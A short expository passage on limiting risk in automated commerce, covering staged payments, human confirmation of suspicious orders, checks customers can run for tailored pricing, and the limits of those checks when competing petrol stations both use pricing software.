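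Smaller instalments achieve part of this without new technology. A supplier who does a $600 job in six stages and collects an equal payment after each one risks $100 at a time. With 12 stages, the supplier risks $50 at a time but has to send more invoices.

If an offer looks too good, the counterparty can ask for a person to confirm it. A mill that receives an order at $2,000 a tonne could email the bakery's owner before shipping any flour. The mill would probably lose the order, but avoid a dispute about whether it should have known something was wrong. If the owner confirmed the price, she could hardly call it unexpected later. Businesses that trade regularly can also agree in advance who bears the risk.

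Individual customers have less bargaining power, but they can check whether a price is tailored to them by requesting it from another account or with a different postcode. One comparison proves little, because the seller may be testing prices at random.

None of this helps a driver with two petrol stations nearby that both use pricing software. The driver can choose the lower price, but can't tell what either station would charge if its rival set prices by hand.
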